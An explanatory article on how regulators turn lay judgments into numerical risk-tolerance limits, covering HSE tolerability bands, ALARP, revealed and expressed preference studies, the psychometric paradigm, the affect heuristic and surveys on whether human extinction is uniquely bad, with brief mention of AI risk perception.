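# How Lay Judgments Are Turned into Limits on Catastrophic Risk

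## What a risk-tolerance figure is and how lay judgments become one

A risk-tolerance figure is the amount of risk of some harm that a society is prepared to live with, expressed as a number. British safety regulators, for example, treat a yearly chance of death of 1 in 10,000 as the most that a large industrial plant may impose on anyone living nearby. Authorities use such figures to license reactors, to decide whether houses may stand below a steep slope, and to tell engineers when they may stop adding safeguards. The figures matter most for rare disasters, where nobody can wait and count deaths before judging whether the risk was too high. More recently, the question of how much risk to tolerate has come up for advanced artificial intelligence.

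Engineers can estimate how large a risk is, but some people hold that the lay public, meaning people with no professional expertise in the hazard, should decide how much risk is tolerable. Sir Frank Layfield took roughly that view in his 1986 report of a public inquiry into the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England. He wrote that "the opinion of the public should underlie the evaluation of risk" and recommended that the national safety regulator publish guidelines on tolerable levels. The regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, did so in 1988. Its 1992 revision, *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations*, sets out much of the vocabulary that regulators in several countries now share.

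Toka Tū Ake EQC's *Natural Hazard Risk Tolerance Literature Review* (2023), from New Zealand's public insurer against natural disasters, defines risk tolerance as a readiness to bear a risk. It distinguishes this from the limit beyond which people treat the risk differently. Readiness is not itself a number, so someone has to turn it into a limit. The review found that limits for risk to life vary a great deal between countries and between hazards.

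### Tolerable, broadly acceptable, intolerable

Safety regulation distinguishes "tolerable" from "acceptable" risks, although the two words mean nearly the same thing in everyday English. In the Health and Safety Executive's usage, a tolerable risk is one that people will live with for the sake of a benefit, provided that someone controls it properly, keeps it under review and reduces it further where possible. A broadly acceptable risk is so low that the regulator expects no further effort to reduce it. An intolerable risk cannot be justified in ordinary circumstances. The Natural Hazards Commission Toka Tū Ake, the same New Zealand body under its new name, uses nearly the same bands in its *Risk Tolerance Methodology* (2025) and suggests tying each to an action: remove an intolerable risk, reduce a tolerable one, monitor an acceptable one.

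*Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, the Health and Safety Executive's 2001 policy statement, ties tolerability to a willingness "by society as a whole", and adds that some people may still object to taking the risk or to having others impose it on them. A limit can therefore stand even though a minority rejects it, which leaves open how large a minority would be too large.

Risks in the tolerable band fall under a rule called ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable". Whoever creates the risk must keep reducing it until the cost of going further is grossly disproportionate to the gain. An operator whose risk is just below the numerical limit may therefore still have to reduce it. How much the operator must spend depends on where in the band the risk lies. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, a report to the British prime minister (Fingleton 2025), describes how the nuclear industry interprets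 the rule. Near the top of the band, an operator may refuse a safety measure only if it costs about ten times as much as the benefit, and near the bottom the factor is one. So if a new filter would prevent harm worth £1 million, an operator near the top might have to spend up to £10 million on it. The law is less settled than the practice. A Supreme Court judge, Lord Mance, called the phrase "gross disproportion" an "unjustified gloss" on the statute, and lawyers disagree about whether his remark is legally binding.

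### Individual risk and societal risk

Individual risk is the yearly probability that a hazard kills a particular person. Societal risk is the risk of accidents that kill many people at once. Describing it takes two numbers, the frequency of such accidents and the number of people who die in them. Two hazards can therefore pose the same individual risk but different societal risks.

Suppose a hazard gives each of a city's one million inhabitants an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of death each year. The city should expect 100 deaths a year. Road traffic in Britain carried about the same risk per person when the Health and Safety Executive wrote. If the yearly probability *p* stays constant, the probability of death over *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, leaving aside other causes of death. Over 80 years, that comes to about 0.8%.

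Suppose instead that there is a 1% chance per century that a single event kills everyone on Earth. Spread evenly over the century, this is a yearly probability of 1 − 0.99^(1/100), again about 1 in 10,000. Each person's yearly risk of dying from the event is the same, since it would kill everyone.

| | Separate deaths | One event that kills everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly risk to each person | 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 10,000 |
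| Risk to each person over 80 years | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Expected deaths a year per million people | 100 | about 100 |
| Actual deaths per million in nearly every year | roughly 80 to 120 | none |
| Chance that nobody remains after a century | effectively zero | 1% |

A person who cares only about their own survival has no reason to prefer one hazard to the other. But the city with the traffic survives the deaths, and its population can replace itself. Multiplying frequency by the number of deaths doesn't show this difference either, because the product is the same in both columns.

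Frequency alone is just as uninformative. The Health and Safety Executive judged in its 1988 edition that one considerable accident per 10,000 years, from a whole programme of modern reactors, would be just tolerable. The 1992 edition uses an accident with 100 to 1,000 immediate or eventual deaths for comparisons of this kind. A 1% chance of human extinction per century works out to the same frequency, but no one would read the nuclear judgment as permission for it. Engineers therefore plot frequency against number of deaths on a graph called an F-N curve.

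The Executive would have preferred a fuller measure and outlined one called "detriment", which would add up the deaths, the ruined land, the cost of the emergency and the political shock, all weighted by their probability. There was no agreed way to value these things, so for practical purposes it dropped the idea and instead counted the deaths in a typical large accident.

The formula for converting between yearly risk and risk over a century assumes that the danger is the same every year, which often isn't true. The Natural Hazards Commission Toka Tū Ake warns that the impacts of coastal flooding can grow exponentially as the period lengthens, so a house by the sea may be an acceptable risk for 50 years but not for 75. In the extinction example, if the century's entire 1% risk fell within a single decade, the yearly risk in that decade would be about 1 in 1,000, ten times the average for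 the century.

### Who sets the level

The calculations above do not settle which risks people should tolerate, and engineers tend to acknowledge this in their guidelines. *Natural Hazards Risk Tolerance Criteria* (Dercole, 2009) is a report to the council of North Vancouver, Canada, on landslides and similar dangers. It quotes the professional association of British Columbia's engineers and geoscientists, which says that defining levels of safety is "not the role of a Professional Engineer or Professional Geoscientist". The association says local or provincial government must do it, "after considering a range of social values".

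The reasoning is that a limit distributes benefits and dangers between people. In an example from the Health and Safety Executive, a dam endangers those who live below it and supplies others who live far away, and an engineer cannot tell from a failure rate whether that exchange is fair. The Executive concluded that Parliament and the public, not regulators, must weigh the benefits of nuclear power against its risks. Legal liability is another reason. Dercole points out that courts generally shield a council's genuine policy decisions from liability but not the case-by-case decisions of its staff.

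In practice, elected officials have often left this job undone. Fingleton found that the British government had never made clear enough what counts as tolerable risk in the nuclear sector, so regulators had decided for themselves. The review recommended that the government define the term, because the definition depends on how society weighs the benefits of nuclear power against its dangers. Ministers told the UK Parliament in March 2026 that they would convene an independent expert panel on how to interpret the existing framework. A panel of experts is an odd way to find out what society values. The panel was to report by June, according to *UK government issues comprehensive reforms on nuclear regulation*, a summary by the law firm Reed Smith. Wangmo (2026) reported in *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* that some of the promised clarifications of risk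 definitions were more than 90 days late at the end of September.

### Four steps from answers to a limit

There are several ways of finding out what the public will tolerate, and they look very different from one another. Some researchers run surveys, others study the risks people already take, and others again put a few dozen citizens in a room for several weekends. All of them go through the same four steps:

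1. Choose what to ask.
2. Collect the answers.
3. Combine them into one.
4. Convert the result into a limit that a regulator can apply.

An "answer" here may be an action, such as taking a dangerous job. Each step involves choices, which can change the final figure by a factor of ten or more.

A risk-tolerance figure depends on the question people were asked. If they say they would tolerate a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, they could mean per year or per lifetime. Over 80 years, a lifetime chance of 1 in 10,000 is only about 1 in 800,000 a year. The figure also depends on whether the question is about deaths or years of life lost. Radiation mostly kills through cancers late in life, and the Health and Safety Executive estimated that such a death typically shortens life by about 15 years, compared with 35 for a death in an accident. Measured in years lost, a radiation death counts as only 0.43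 of an accidental death, so the tolerable number of radiation deaths more than doubles.

The Executive's limit for workers is an example of what can happen in the second step. The Executive did not run a survey to set it. Instead, it looked at the risks that workers in Britain already faced and chose 1 in 1,000 a year as the most that "substantial groups" of them ordinarily accept. It excluded fishermen, helicopter pilots, divers and demolition workers, whose risks were higher, but still based the limit on the more dangerous industries. The average risk in manufacturing was nearer 1 in 20,000 a year, and a limit based on that average would have been twenty times stricter.

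The method used to combine people's answers can affect the final figure more than anything else. If five people were asked for the highest yearly risk of death they would tolerate from a nearby plant, their answers might be 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000, 1 in 100,000, 1 in a million and 1 in 10 million. The ordinary average of these is about 1 in 450. The median, or middle answer, is 1 in 100,000. The geometric mean, which averages the number of zeros, is about 1 in 40,000. None of these is the correct one, and choosing between them means deciding how much weight to give the highest and lowest answers. If one of the five had answered "no risk at all", the geometric mean would have been zero, whatever the other four answered.

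Averaging over the people at risk raises a similar problem. Michael Barnes, who led the inquiry into a proposed reactor at Hinkley Point, suggested a limit of 1 in 5,000 for the average worker at a plant. The Health and Safety Executive declined to make this a standard of tolerability because the average depends on who counts as a worker. If 100 people at a plant each run a risk of 1 in 1,000, also counting 900 office staff who run almost no risk lowers the average to about 1 in 10,000 without making anyone safer.

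The Executive then converted the limit for workers into one for the public by dividing it by ten, which gave 1 in 10,000. It wanted a lower limit for the public because workers know about their risks and have some choice in the matter, while the public has no choice and includes especially vulnerable people. But it did not show how it arrived at ten rather than five or fifty. Barnes wanted 1 in 100,000 for the public around Hinkley Point. The Executive kept 1 in 10,000 as the limit for all industries and adopted Barnes's figure as a benchmark for new nuclear stations, partly because they could broadly achieve it. The benchmark therefore reflects what engineers can build as well as what people will tolerate.

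The Executive set the bottom of the tolerable band at one in a million a year because a risk of this size "does not worry us". It compared the figure with the chance of electrocution at home. Nuclear regulators later converted the figure into a radiation dose, and Fingleton retraces the calculation. The standard model puts the added risk of death at 5% per sievert, the unit of radiation dose. Dividing one in a million by 5% gives a target of 0.00002 sieverts, or 0.02 millisieverts, a year for people living outside the site. The average person in Britain receives over a hundred times that much. Fingleton thinks the target is far too strict and objects to the model, which assumes that harm is proportional to dose, however small the dose. Whether or not this objection is right, much of the target's strictness comes from the model, on which no lay person expressed a view.

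### Very small probabilities and losses without survivors

Two difficulties affect every technique, and both grow as the disaster gets rarer and larger.

The probabilities are outside anyone's experience. People have some feel for a risk of 1 in 10,000, because they know the roads and may know someone who died on them. The Health and Safety Executive compared one in a million to the chance of picking out one particular grain from a pound of sugar, but most people probably wouldn't give a different answer if the sugar weighed ten pounds. Experts have no experience of such rare events either, so they multiply the probabilities of more common failures. In the Executive's example, a reactor's main feedwater pumps fail once in 100 years and its shutdown system fails once in 100,000 demands, so both fail together once in 10 million years, provided that nothing can disable both at once. The Executive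 warned against taking a figure like one in a million literally.

The other difficulty is that nobody survives some disasters to learn from them. Ordinary safety regulation depends on survivors. The Executive admitted that it could not predict how often operators would badly misunderstand the state of a plant, because there had been too few such incidents, and it expected the models to improve with more data. Its definition of a tolerable risk also requires people to keep the risk under review and reduce it as they learn. After a disaster that kills everyone, nobody can use the data to correct the limit. Years without a disaster don't help much either. The probability of a century without extinction is 99% if the risk is 1% a century and 90% if it is 10%, so surviving a century is very weak evidence about which risk is the true one.

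## Inferring tolerance from behaviour, and asking people directly

The Health and Safety Executive based its limit for workers on risks that workers already ran. The American engineer Chauncey Starr, in *Social benefit versus technological risk* (1969), had proposed a similar approach for technologies across a whole society. He argued that society had reached an acceptable balance between each technology's benefits and harms by trial and error. If he was right, researchers can use accident statistics to infer what risks people will tolerate in exchange for a technology's benefits, without asking them. A preference inferred from what people do, or from the risks they already live with, is called a revealed preference.

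### Reading tolerance from accident records

Starr measured risk as deaths per person-hour of exposure to an activity. He thought hourly figures were closer than yearly ones to how people judge an activity, but reported that yearly figures gave similar results. He measured benefit in dollars per year per person involved. For activities that people choose freely, such as hunting or skiing, he used the average participant's spending. Where people have little choice, he estimated how much the activity adds to their income. He valued electric power at about $1,000 a year per American, nearly a quarter of national output per head, by estimating how far output would fall without it.

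He then plotted risk against benefit on logarithmic axes, with separate curves for voluntary and involuntary activities. From the gap between the curves, he concluded that the public accepts voluntary risks roughly 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones. Both curves seemed to rise with the cube of the benefit, so an activity worth twice as much could be eight times as dangerous. In mining, accident rates likewise rose with roughly the cube of the hourly wage.

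Starr also suggested that people use the risk of death from disease as a "psychological yardstick" for other risks. Disease killed roughly 1 American in 100 each year, or about one death per million hours lived. As cars became safer, more people travelled in them, and the risk per hour levelled off slightly below the disease rate. Because nearly everyone was travelling by car by then, he thought this level probably represented a true judgment by society.

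The yardstick would be a very loose limit for a continuous hazard. One death per million hours amounts to a yearly risk of about 1 in 100, a hundred times what British regulators let a plant impose on its neighbours. Dividing by 1,000 for involuntary exposure would lower this to about 1 in 100,000, so the soundness of the limit depends heavily on whether that factor is right.

### The same data, fitted again

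Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, tested these claims at a joint research project of the International Atomic Energy Agency and the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis. They used a computer to fit new curves to Starr's data. For voluntary activities, risk rose with benefit to the power 1.8. The involuntary curve had only four points, and one of them, natural hazards, had an arbitrary position on the benefit axis because no benefit had been assigned to it. Without that point, risk rose with about the sixth power of benefit. Doubling the benefit would then multiply the tolerated risk by 3.5 for voluntary activities and by 64 for involuntary ones, instead of by eight for both.

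This also undermines the factor of 1,000. Two curves with different powers are not parallel, so the gap between them changes with the level of benefit. With powers of 1.8 and 6, a thousandfold gap at one level of benefit would disappear at a level about five times higher. The refitted curves do cross, and Otway and Cohen called any numerical ratio between voluntary and involuntary risks speculative. They also had little confidence in their own curves, since moving a single point could change them greatly.

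Otway and Cohen valued electricity by the output of the industry that supplies it, and got at most about $100 per person instead of $1,000. Under a third-power law, a tenfold difference in benefit corresponds to a thousandfold difference in tolerated risk. So if electric power had been on the original involuntary curve, the lower valuation would have moved it to the voluntary one.

The voluntary and involuntary labels are also doubtful. The three remaining involuntary points were motor vehicles, commercial aviation and electric power. In *What makes risk acceptable?*, Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016) had 75 Americans rate how freely people take on various risks, from 1 for voluntary to 7 for involuntary. Motor vehicles averaged 3.0 and commercial aviation 2.9, both on the voluntary side of the midpoint of 4, while electric power averaged 4.2. Classifying the risks by these ratings would leave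 only electric power on the involuntary curve.

The mining result depended on treating the whole wage as payment for danger, although miners would also expect to be paid for safe work. Otway and Cohen subtracted a basic wage of about $2.00 an hour, and the third-power relationship between wages and accidents became roughly a straight line. For example, one mine might pay $2.50 an hour and another $4.00, with four times as many accidents at the second. The second mine's total wage is 1.6 times the first's, and 1.6 cubed is about four. But the part of the wage above $2.00 is $0.50 at the first mine and $2.00 at the second, which is also a factor of four, so accidents rise in proportion to that part.

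Even the straight line is questionable. Guides to setting industrial wages attributed at most 10% of pay to danger, far less than the 50% left after subtracting $2.00 from a $4.00 wage. Larger coal mines generally paid more than small ones despite having fewer accidents. When Connolly and Mazur, two earlier critics, added other kinds of mining and more American states, they found no good grounds for inferring any relationship.

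As for disease, the levelling-off has other possible explanations. While travel by car increased about sevenfold, disposable income roughly quadrupled after inflation, so many people may have begun driving because they could now afford a car. Otway and Cohen argued that the graph couldn't show that risk was the cause, but they didn't claim to have shown that income was. Starr had qualified his results, and Otway and Cohen aimed their reanalysis mainly at people who cited them as "quasi-laws" of human behaviour.

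### Whether living with a risk means accepting it

People may live with a risk without having agreed to it, a more basic difficulty that better data would not remove. One of Starr's own examples is the risk of dying in the Vietnam War. Averaged over the whole American population, it was close to the risk from disease. For people in their twenties, who did most of the fighting, it was about ten times their normal death rate. Many of the soldiers were conscripts. Hardly anyone faced the average risk, and we cannot infer from it whether those who faced the larger one had accepted it.

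The geneticist Joshua Lederberg made a related objection in *Atomic Risk Hard to Rate in Terms of Electrocution*, a 1970 column in the *Washington Post*. What a household spends on safer wiring and appliance upkeep is some evidence of how much it values safety from electrocution. But nobody can buy a private reduction in the risk of a reactor accident ("I am not sure where I could emigrate," Lederberg wrote), so people's spending can't show how much they value safety from one.

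They also need to know what they are choosing. Accident records show how dangerous an activity was, but not how dangerous people thought it was, and Otway and Cohen point out that people act on their beliefs. If smokers in 1940 underestimated the danger of cigarettes, their smoking does not show that they accepted the true risk. The risk of death does not always decide the choice either, since some people take risks for prestige and hardly think about the physical danger.

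Economists have since looked for better evidence in wages by estimating how much extra pay workers receive for dangerous jobs. If 10,000 workers each get an extra $100 a year for an added 1 in 10,000 chance of death, they receive $1 million in total for one expected death. Graham and Vaupel (1981) cite nine such studies, with results spread fairly evenly from $300,000 to $3.5 million. In this example, that range would mean extra pay of $30 to $350 a year. The method assumes that workers know the risks and can change jobs, which may not be true of a miner in a town with one employer.

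Otway and Cohen grant that revealed preferences come from actual decisions rather than artificial laboratory conditions. This advantage is smaller if the people affected did not make the decisions.

### Asking how much safer things should be

In *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), the psychologists Fischhoff, Slovic, Lichtenstein, Read and Combs asked people directly for their preferences, called expressed preferences, instead of inferring them from behaviour. The 76 respondents were Oregon members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, and their spouses. They judged 30 activities and technologies, including food colouring, bicycles, surgery, handguns and nuclear power.

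One group rated the benefits to society and the other rated the risk of death. Each respondent gave the lowest item on their list a 10, and gave a 20 to an item that seemed twice as risky or beneficial. Everyone then said whether the present risk of each activity was too high, acceptable or lower than it needed to be. Those who thought it too high wrote how many times safer the activity should be, and those who thought it could be higher wrote how many times riskier it could be. The instructions defined an acceptable risk as one where extra safety would no longer be worth its cost. They also called the task "difficult, if not impossible", and compared it to voting on laws about nuclear power or handguns.

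The researchers divided each activity's risk rating by the average "times safer" figure to get its acceptable risk. An activity with a risk of 50 that people wanted to be five times safer would have an acceptable risk of 10. Both numbers are points on a rating scale, not probabilities.

Respondents judged the risk too high in half of their judgments and acceptable in 40%. In the other 10%, they thought the activity could acceptably be riskier. These answers are hard to reconcile with the claim that trial and error had already brought society to acceptable balances of risk and benefit. Respondents also didn't see the more beneficial activities as riskier, which would be expected if society had been trading risk against benefit.

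Starr's other regularities held, but more weakly. Acceptable risk rose with perceived benefit, with a correlation of 0.42 among people who had rated risks and 0.31 among those who had rated benefits, so benefit accounted for only about 18% and 10% of the variation. For a given benefit, respondents also accepted more risk if the activity was voluntary, or if the risk was familiar, controllable, immediate or precisely known. These qualities tend to occur together, so the gap between voluntary and involuntary risks may partly reflect another quality, such as control. Psychologists who studied such qualities more widely later grouped them under dread and unfamiliarity.

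### The answers 35 years later

Other researchers used the approach in Norway, Hungary and Korea, but Fox-Glassman and Weber found little work on how the answers had changed over time. In 2013 they repeated the study online with nearly the same wording and the same 30 activities. They recruited 83 Americans and dropped eight who had clearly not read the instructions.

| | 1978 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|
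| Respondents | 76 | 75 |
| Judgments that the risk was too high | 50% | 25.8% |
| Judgments that it was acceptable | 40% | 66.4% |
| Judgments that it could be higher | 10% | 7.7% |
| Correlation of perceived risk with the reduction wanted | 0.66 and 0.75 | 0.19 and 0.25 |
| Correlation of acceptable risk with perceived benefit | 0.31 and 0.42 | −0.19 and −0.12 |

People still ranked the activities in much the same order, with a rank correlation between the two years of 0.83 for risk and 0.91 for benefit. Their views of what was acceptable had changed much more. They now found most of the risks acceptable, and acceptable risk no longer rose with benefit. The small negative correlations in the table are statistically indistinguishable from zero.

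Fox-Glassman and Weber think many of the activities had become safer. Deaths from firearms in the United States, for example, had fallen from 16 per 100,000 people in 1975 to 10.4 in 2011. But the samples also differed. The 1978 respondents belonged to a socially active and fairly liberal group, and may have set stricter standards than most Americans would. Neither study was large enough to separate these explanations.

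Some of the 2013 figures are hard to take at face value. Handguns had the highest risk rating, 77, yet on average respondents wanted almost no reduction. Skiing had a rating of 29, and the 33 people who had rated risks wanted it to be 12 times safer. By this calculation, the acceptable risk of handguns was 28 times that of skiing. The figure of 12 is a geometric mean, which a minority of very large answers can raise substantially. If two thirds of the group had called skiing acceptable, as respondents did across all the activities, the remaining third would have had to want it about 1,800 times safer on average.

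People may also have struggled with the question. Pilot respondents found this part of the survey taxing, and the final participants got $3 for about an hour and a half of work. These participants agreed with one another less than the 1978 respondents did about which activities needed to be safer. So the study is weak evidence that benefit no longer matters to people, and better evidence that answers to "how many times safer?" are an unstable basis for a limit.

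Turning the ratings into a limit requires dividing the current risk by how many times safer people want the activity to be. The 2013 respondents who had rated risks wanted motor vehicles to be 7.9 times safer, and those who had rated benefits wanted them to be 4.7 times safer. Road crashes killed about 1 in 10,000 Americans that year, so the limits would be about 1 in 80,000 and 1 in 47,000 a year. These limits differ even though both groups answered the same question about acceptability, but across all 30 activities the two groups' answers did not differ significantly.

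### Cheap answers and forced choices

Critics of expressed preferences object that respondents give up nothing when they answer. A person who wants cars to be eight times safer does not have to drive more slowly or pay for a stronger car. The instructions did mention that safety has a price but gave no figures, so respondents had to imagine what they would be giving up. Surveys that ask people to value safety in money are meant to fix this, but they have problems of their own.

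Defenders of asking people directly can reply that voters give nothing up by voting either, and that laws about dangerous technologies rest on votes. They can also argue that behaviour is a poor guide to what people want if every available option is dangerous.

The two methods do not reliably give upper and lower bounds on tolerable risk. Inference from behaviour can make limits too loose, because it counts unavoidable risks as tolerated. Surveys can make limits too strict, because people can ask for safety without paying for it. The 1978 survey answers were fairly consistent with this, but in 2013 people asked for no change in two thirds of their judgments. Cole and Withey (1981), in *Perspectives on Risk Perceptions*, reviewed work in psychology, sociology and political science, and doubted that researchers could identify socially acceptable thresholds at all.

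### A disaster with no record

Fischhoff (2015) points out in *The realities of risk-cost-benefit analysis* that the effects of new technologies must often be inferred long before anyone experiences them. A disaster that has never happened has no death record, so a researcher who relies on behaviour has to use the record of another hazard. Starr did this for nuclear power. According to Lederberg, he counted four deaths a year for each large conventional power station and took this as the level that society accepted from electricity. He then assumed that a reactor catastrophe would cause ten fatal cancers per million people. At four deaths a year, society would accept such a catastrophe every two and a half years. The owners would need the plant to last at least 30 years to recover their investment, so protecting their money would require a safer reactor than protecting the public would.

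Lederberg objected that nobody knew whether the fallout would cause five cancers or 500. The same rule would permit a catastrophe every 15 months if it caused five cancers and every 125 years if it caused 500. The calculation also left out genetic damage and injuries to unborn children. It treated a sudden catastrophe as interchangeable with a steady series of accidents, although people's tolerance of such accidents cannot show whether they would accept a catastrophe. The original argument from trial and error is even weaker for catastrophes, because it depends on errors that a society can survive and correct.

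A survey can at least ask people how many times safer a technology should be, but the answer requires a starting point, and the respondents got no estimate of how likely a nuclear accident was. In 2013, those who rated risks gave nuclear power the second-highest rating and wanted it to be 2.5 times safer, a smaller improvement than they wanted for cars. That answer gives a limit of 1 in 25,000 a year if engineers put the annual chance of a major accident at 1 in 10,000, but 1 in 2.5 million if they put it at 1 in a million.

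## Dread, unfamiliarity and irreversibility as influences on tolerance

Respondents in the 1978 survey accepted more risk from an activity if it was voluntary, familiar or controllable. If such qualities affect what people will tolerate, a regulator cannot take a limit the public accepts for one hazard and apply it to another. Psychologists study these qualities by asking people to rate many hazards on each of them, an approach called the psychometric paradigm.

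### How nine ratings become two dimensions

Fox-Glassman and Weber had their respondents rate all 30 activities on nine seven-point scales, and averaged the answers. These are the averages for three of the activities on seven of the scales:

| Scale, from 1 to 7 | Nuclear power | Food colouring | Bicycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary to involuntary | 5.1 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| Immediate to delayed | 4.4 | 5.7 | 3.1 |
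| Known to those exposed, to unknown | 3.6 | 5.0 | 2.2 |
| Uncontrollable to controllable | 2.2 | 4.2 | 5.4 |
| New to old | 3.7 | 4.1 | 6.4 |
| Kills one at a time, to many at once | 6.0 | 2.6 | 2.3 |
| Common to dreaded | 5.3 | 2.1 | 1.6 |

The scales overlap a lot. People tended to dread the activities they thought uncontrollable (the correlation between control and dread was −0.70). If they thought the people exposed to a risk didn't understand it, they usually thought scientists understood it less well too (0.85). Factor analysis uses these overlaps to replace the nine scales with a few dimensions, each a weighted combination of the scales. The first dimension accounts for as much of the variation in the ratings as possible, and the next accounts for as much as possible of what remains.

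Two dimensions accounted for 84% of the variation in 2013. "Unknown risk" depends mostly on whether the people exposed understand the risk, how new it is, whether scientists understand it and how long the harm takes to appear. "Dread risk" depends mostly on dread itself, lack of control and the potential to kill many people at once. Researchers can plot each activity on a map using its scores on the two dimensions.

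Paul Slovic, one of the researchers behind the 1978 survey, published the best-known map, which covers 81 hazards, in *Perception of risk* (1987). Nuclear reactor accidents and radioactive waste scored high on both dread and unfamiliarity, and bicycles and home swimming pools scored low on both. People dreaded handguns but thought they understood the risk, while microwave ovens were unfamiliar but caused little dread. Dread mattered more for policy, because the higher a hazard's dread score, the riskier people thought it was, the more they wanted the risk reduced and the stricter the regulation they favoured. Experts' ratings mostly followed expected annual deaths and had little to do with either dimension.

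How people rate a hazard for dread and unknown risk can change over time. In 1978, nuclear power was an outlier on both dimensions. By 2013, it was still the most dreaded of the 30 activities but ranked only tenth for unknown risk. A limit that was stricter because a technology was unfamiliar would have to loosen as people got used to it, even if the technology stayed the same.

These dimensions predict perceived risk much better than tolerance, which is a bigger problem for anyone who wants to derive limits from them. In the 2013 data, they explained 60% of the differences between activities in perceived risk but only 21% in acceptable risk. Respondents also did not set lower acceptable risks for activities they dreaded more. This may be a product of the calculation, because most people wanted no change, so their "acceptable risk" largely repeats their perceived risk.

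### What averages conceal

Lennart Sjöberg, a Swedish psychologist, argued in *A Discussion of the Limitations of the Psychometric and Cultural Theory Approaches* that even the psychometric model's success in explaining perceived risk rested on a "statistical illusion", because researchers had averaged the ratings before analysing them. The model explained only about 20% of the variance in individual ratings of perceived risk, and less for acceptability. Times Higher Education's *Signed-up members of the at-risk register* puts the figure at perhaps 15% for tolerance, or for the demand for risk reduction.

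Averaging ratings across people can greatly increase the share of variance that dread and unfamiliarity explain. Suppose that differences between hazards on which everyone agrees contribute one unit of variance to the ratings, and that differences between people contribute four. If dread and unfamiliarity account for all of the agreed differences, they explain 1/(1 + 4), or 20%, of the variance in individual ratings. Averaging over 75 people divides the variance from differences between people by 75, so the same two dimensions explain 1/(1 + 4/75), or about 95%, of the variance in the averaged ratings.

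Both percentages are correct, but they measure different things. The analysis of averages can explain why people as a group worry more about reactors than bicycles, but it can't predict what any one person thinks of reactors. A regulator who relied on it wouldn't know how many people rejected the resulting limit.

Bronfman, Cifuentes and colleagues (2007), in *Accounting for Variation in the Explanatory Power of the Psychometric Paradigm*, agreed that averaging inflates the relationships. But they noticed that most of the studies that avoided averaging had also examined differences between people instead of differences between hazards. Either change could have lowered the percentages. *Participant-focused analysis* (2008) then reported that the classic dimensions seem to explain individual people's judgments better than researchers had thought. The 20% figure may therefore be too low, but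 this doesn't strengthen the results on acceptability, which were poor even with averages.

Sjöberg also thought the model left out important qualities. One of these, in *Perceived information technology risks and attitudes* (Sjöberg, 2002), is "tampering with nature", which he considered important to whether people accept a technology. Times Higher Education similarly attributes most opposition to nuclear waste sites to a feeling that the hazard is "unnatural". But people who already oppose a waste site may call it unnatural to express that opposition, in which case the word would predict their opposition without explaining it. The model's defenders can point to many successful replications, but in *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication* (2006), Sjöberg objected that these had used the same misleading method.

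### When liking a technology makes it seem safer

Ali Alhakami and Paul Slovic found in 1994 that people often don't judge an activity's risk and benefit separately. The more beneficial they thought an activity was, the less risky they tended to think it, and this pattern was related to how favourably they viewed the activity overall. Asking people what risk they will tolerate for the sake of a benefit, however, assumes that they can judge the two separately and then weigh them against each other.

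In 2000, Melissa Finucane and colleagues argued that people infer both the risk and the benefit of a technology from their feelings about it, which they called the affect heuristic. In one experiment, they gave respondents less time for analysis, and the inverse relationship between perceived risk and perceived benefit became stronger. In another, they gave people information about only the risk or only the benefit of technologies such as nuclear power. People who read that the benefit was high tended to lower their estimate of the risk, even though they had read nothing about it.

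Fox-Glassman and Weber found no relationship between average risk ratings and average benefit ratings across their 30 activities. But no respondent rated both, so they could not test whether the two were related in an individual's judgments.

The heuristic makes answers to trade-off questions hard for a regulator to interpret. In a hypothetical survey, people accept a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 from a plant with modest benefits and 1 in 1,000 from a plant with large ones. They may be willing to bear ten times the risk for the larger benefit. Or the description of the benefits may have made them think the second plant was ten times safer than the survey claimed, in which case their tolerance has not changed. Stating the probability in the question does not solve this, because people may not believe it.

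Views of artificial intelligence show the same pattern. Gabbiadini et al. (2024) found that its perceived social value and perceived social risk were "antagonistic" dimensions. Dolan (2025), in *A major new study charts the surprising ways people weigh AI’s risks*, describes research in which perceived usefulness influenced people's evaluations of AI more than safety fears did. A survey that opened with AI's benefits might therefore produce a looser limit partly by making AI seem safer.

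### Losses that nobody can undo

None of the nine scales measures whether a society could recover from a disaster. A hazard can score the maximum for "catastrophic" by killing many people at once, even if far more people survive.

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Schubert, Caviola and Faber tested whether people give extra weight to a final loss. They adapted a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit and asked people to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills 100%. They then asked those who ranked the outcomes in that order, from best to worst, which difference in badness was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80% dead or the one between 80% and 100%. The first difference involves four times as many deaths as the second. The researchers classified people who still chose the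 second as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

Their main samples were 1,251 people in Britain, 855 Americans and 196 Oxford students. They also asked 71 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause. The table gives the percentage who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who ranked the outcomes in the expected order. A dash means the researchers did not use that version with that group.

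| Version of the question | Britain | United States | Oxford students | Existential-risk group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Reminder of long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Survivors' descendants have a very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

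The zebra and sterility versions were meant to draw attention away from immediate human deaths. Both raised the percentage of people who found extinction uniquely bad, although the effect of the sterility version in the United States narrowly missed statistical significance. The reminder was that humanity could recover from the 80% catastrophe and have a long future, whereas extinction would leave it no future. The plain question already implied this, yet roughly twice as many people found extinction uniquely bad when reminded. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people neglect long-term consequences unless prompted to consider them. Some respondents may also have taken the reminder as a hint about which answer the researchers wanted.

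People who chose the first difference may still have cared about the loss of the future. Suppose the deaths of all eight billion people now alive count as 1, and the loss of the future counts as *L*. If humanity would recover from the smaller catastrophe, the first difference is 0.8 and the second is 0.2 + *L*, so someone should choose the second only if *L* is more than 0.6. A person who thought the loss of the future was half as bad as those eight billion deaths would still choose the first, and would count as not finding extinction uniquely bad.

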